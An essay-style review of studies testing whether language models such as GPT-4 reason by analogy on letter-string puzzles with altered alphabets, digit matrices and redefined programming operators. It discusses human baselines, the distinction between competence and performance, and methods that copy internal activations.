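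Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data. They shuffled the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt, as in this puzzle (with only the two relevant parts of the alphabet shown):

```
... b f z t n ... p d i c s ...

b f z t  ->  b f z n
p d i c  ->  ?
```

Here n follows t, and s follows c, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet for the last step would write p d i d. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types of these puzzles.

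Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or by replacing it with a list of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while three GPT models did worse with the altered ones. Across all alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45%. In the comprehension checks, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time when letters had moved.

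The models did worst with symbols, which have no familiar order to interfere with the new one. Conflict with the learned alphabet therefore can't be the main cause of that drop. (The simplest symbol puzzles included only two of the six types, so the comparison is rough.)

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that language models do poorly on these puzzles because they are bad at counting items in a list, which a solver has to do to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually wrote a few lines to look up the positions, although the prompt didn't suggest this, and it did about as well as people. Their error counts imply that it solved 70 of 120 puzzles.

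In the final version of their article, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) add a control. GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the puzzles, and the version that could run code solved 22.5% when told not to run any, so the improvement came from running code and not from some other difference between the two versions. A chain of thought helped a little, but GPT-4 still did much worse than people. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

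Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise. They reply that solving the puzzle above requires knowing only what "next" means in the shuffled alphabet, not that b is its sixth letter. They also point out that code turns the puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, in which 5 6 7 8 becomes 5 6 7 9.

The two findings about GPT-4 seem to conflict, but they concern different steps. A solver first has to notice that n comes right after t, and then has to find the letter right after c. Lewis and Mitchell's check covers the second step, and the question about distances is closer to the first. GPT-4 may have been able to apply "next" in a new alphabet but unable to recognise it. (The two teams also used different versions of GPT-4.)

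If recognising the relation is part of analogical reasoning, GPT-4 failed at the ability under test, and difficulty with counting does little to excuse the failure. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, tends to support this view. It attributes the failures to several parts of analogy-making, including re-representation (restating a problem in another form). Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so unprompted.

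The results by puzzle type support both sides, because difficulty with counting explains GPT-4's failures on one type but not on another. In the first type, each string continued with a letter two places further on. GPT-4 could use code, but it used code to measure the gap in only one of the ten puzzles, which was also the only one it got right. Code didn't help with the 20 puzzles that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. GPT-4 got all of them wrong, in 16 cases by applying a different rule that also fitted the example, as people often do.

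Counting also can't explain a result from another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests. In a digit matrix, the solver works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid of numbers and fills in the empty cell, normally the last one. When they moved the empty cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, although it could identify where the empty cell was. People's accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. In the usual layout, the answer is the next item in the text, which suits a model trained to continue text. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, so its performance didn't depend on every familiar feature of the test.

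In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, a later study that also included children, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave short letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024.

| Solver | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
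| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

With the Latin alphabet, all four models did about as well as the children or better, but they did worse with the symbols. Trouble finding neighbouring letters explains only part of this. Claude 3.5 named the next and previous items about equally well in all three lists, but its puzzle score still fell by 22 points.

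Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, so their experiment shows only what the models could do without writing intermediate steps. No study in this dispute tested a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to the models of 2026.

### Competence and performance

Webb and colleagues' defence depends on a distinction between competence (the ability someone has) and performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A person who can add may still get a sum wrong when tired or when the numbers are hard to read. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction, and the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf later made a similar case for language models.

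One objection to distinguishing a model's ability from the other demands of a task is that the distinction can excuse any failure. Whenever a model gets something wrong, its defenders can blame an extra demand, such as counting, reading odd symbols or suppressing a habit, and say that the ability is intact. If that defense is always available, test results can't be evidence for or against the ability.

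The claim that an extra demand in the task, rather than poor reasoning, caused a model's low accuracy is credible only if researchers can test it. They should be able to remove that demand and leave the rest of the task unchanged. Accuracy should then recover, but it should not recover when they change something irrelevant. Webb and colleagues came close to this test with their code experiment, in which the same system did badly without running code and well with it. However, running code may have removed more than the extra demand, because it also turned an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers.

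The extra demand must also be separate from the ability being tested, and whether it is depends on how that ability is described. DS-Qwen 32B got 3% of the short programs right with swapped operators but 77% with new symbols. Suppressing a habit is an extra demand if the ability is running a program by definitions in the prompt. The new-symbol condition removes that demand, and the model does fairly well. But if the ability is following the prompt even when it contradicts training, suppressing the habit is the ability being tested, so the difficulty of doing so doesn't excuse the low score with swapped operators.

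A model can also perform well without the competence that a test is supposed to measure, for example by recognising a method's name without reading the code. Evaluators should therefore check successes for shortcuts as carefully as they check failures for extra task demands.

### A fair human baseline

Whether a drop in accuracy is surprising depends partly on how well people would do on the same task. If swapped operators mainly slow people down, as mismatched ink colours do in the Stroop task, accuracy alone would not show the difficulty, because people can pause at each + or write down the new meanings.

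People working on the letter puzzles could look back at the alphabet and think before they answered. The nearest equivalent for a model is writing extra text, but Lewis and Mitchell cut off each model's answer at the closing bracket, and Stevenson and colleagues allowed ten tokens. These comparisons may therefore understate what the models can do.

People's accuracy also falls on some altered puzzles, so their accuracy on easy puzzles is a poor guide to their accuracy on hard ones. When Lewis and Mitchell added one complication, such as reversing the order of the letters, people solved only 36% of the puzzles, and they did much worse with symbols than with letters.

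Thimmaiah, Marinov and their colleagues report no human results for swapped operators. The best people to test would be C programmers, since they too would have to set aside the operators' usual meanings. Someone who has never programmed knows + well but has no experience with &&. The researchers should give the programmers paper, a practice example and unlimited time, and record how long they take. If a short table of the new meanings suits people better than 78 formal rules, the models should get the table as well.

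If the programmers' accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, DS-Qwen's fall to 3% would be far larger than the drop that breaking a habit normally causes. If the programmers' accuracy fell to 60%, o3-mini's 63% with small-step rules would look like the normal effect of strong habits.

Equal scores wouldn't mean that people and models use the same method. Hodel and West use their human results only to check that the puzzles are reasonable, not as evidence for or against GPT-3's ability. A human baseline for swapped operators would be most useful for the same purpose.

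### Evidence beyond the score

If many of a model's wrong answers matched what the symbols' usual meanings would produce, that would show that the model failed because of those meanings and not because the computations were long. It would not show whether the model missed the new definitions or noticed them and then reverted to the usual ones.

Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the ordinary alphabet in letter puzzles instead of the one in the prompt, an error people hardly ever made. But the published counts combine this error with several others, such as adding two letters instead of one. Together, these errors made up about a third of GPT-4's sampled errors and 15% of people's.

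Testing the same program in several forms is more informative than comparing averages. Suppose a model gets 80% of programs right in each of the standard, swap and new-symbol conditions. If it succeeds on the same programs each time, it gets 80% of them right in all three conditions. If its successes are independent across conditions, that figure drops to about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The first pattern suggests that the model has one method that works whatever the symbols are, and that some programs are too hard for it. Neither pattern shows how the model would handle an untested change, such as a new meaning for `while`.

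Researchers can also check the steps a model writes. A line such as "10 + 4 = 6" in the chain of thought shows that the model followed the symbol's new meaning at that step. However, the model may not use everything it writes. To test whether it does, researchers could change one value partway through, such as c = 6 to c = 7, and let the model continue. If the later lines use 7, the written steps matter to the answer. If the model still gives the original answer, it probably computed that answer some other way.

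Interventions inside the network give the most direct evidence about how a model reaches its answer. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) describes three groups of attention heads. The first turns tokens into abstract variables, the second continues the pattern among those variables, and the third retrieves the token for the predicted variable. If models work this way, part of their processing doesn't depend on which symbols the prompt contains.

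*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applies a similar analysis to letter strings. The researchers paired prompts that began with the same letters but followed different rules. One rule replaced the last letter with the next letter in the alphabet, and the other replaced the first letter with the preceding letter in the alphabet. They copied internal activity from the run on one prompt into the run on the other, then measured how far the scores moved towards the answer for the prompt the activity came from. A shift shows that the copied activity carries information about the rule and that the model uses this information.

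The analysis included only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so it explains the model's successes but not its many failures. With two examples in the prompt, Google's Gemma model got the changed letter right in only 23.6% of the previous-letter puzzles, although it always got the unchanged last letter right.

Observing internal activity without changing it gives weaker evidence. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for a representation of "next" that Llama 3.1 70B shared between letter puzzles and other tasks. The model's accuracy on the puzzles fell as the alphabet became less familiar. They didn't find the pattern they expected from a shared representation, but they note that the tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether the prompt listed the alphabet.

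The same copying method would work for redefined operators. Researchers could write two prompts that differ only in whether the rules define + as addition or subtraction, then copy the activity at the definition from the addition run into the subtraction run. If the model then writes 14 instead of 6 after "10 + 4 =", it was using the definition. If it still writes 6, the activity that was replaced did not produce that answer.

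### Models that pass the swap condition

A model that passes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on short programs, must have used the new operator meanings, because the learned meanings alone would have given the wrong final state on nearly every program. But it may not have applied the supplied rules one by one. The swap changes twelve operators and leaves assignments, loops and branches as they are in C, so a model could use the new meanings to translate the program into ordinary C, then execute it with the rules it learned in training.

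Thimmaiah and colleagues' trace task leaves this possibility open because, after the swap, Gemini got nearly all the final states right but only about a third of the full traces.

Translating redefined symbols into familiar ones is a legitimate way to follow a definition, and people do it too. Whether a model translates matters mainly for predicting where it will fail. A model that translates should do well when the new meaning has a familiar equivalent and worse when it doesn't, for example if each loop must run its body in reverse order on every second iteration. A model that applies the rules directly should do only slightly worse when there is no familiar equivalent.

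Passing is also weak evidence of reasoning in a wider sense. An ordinary interpreter would pass every version of the test, and few people would say that it reasons. The prompt supplies the rules and the program determines their order, so the model never has to decide what is worth working out or whether a rule makes sense. A pass is good evidence that a model can follow a stated definition over a symbol's usual meaning, at least in programs of that length. Gemini scored much lower on the longest programs, so a pass on shorter ones may not carry over.

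QwQ 32B may be a better subject than Gemini for experiments that copy activity between runs. Outside researchers can't do this with Gemini because Google hasn't released its weights, while QwQ's are public. QwQ also handled the swap far better with K rules than with small-step rules, so researchers could compare a success and a failure by the same model on the same program.
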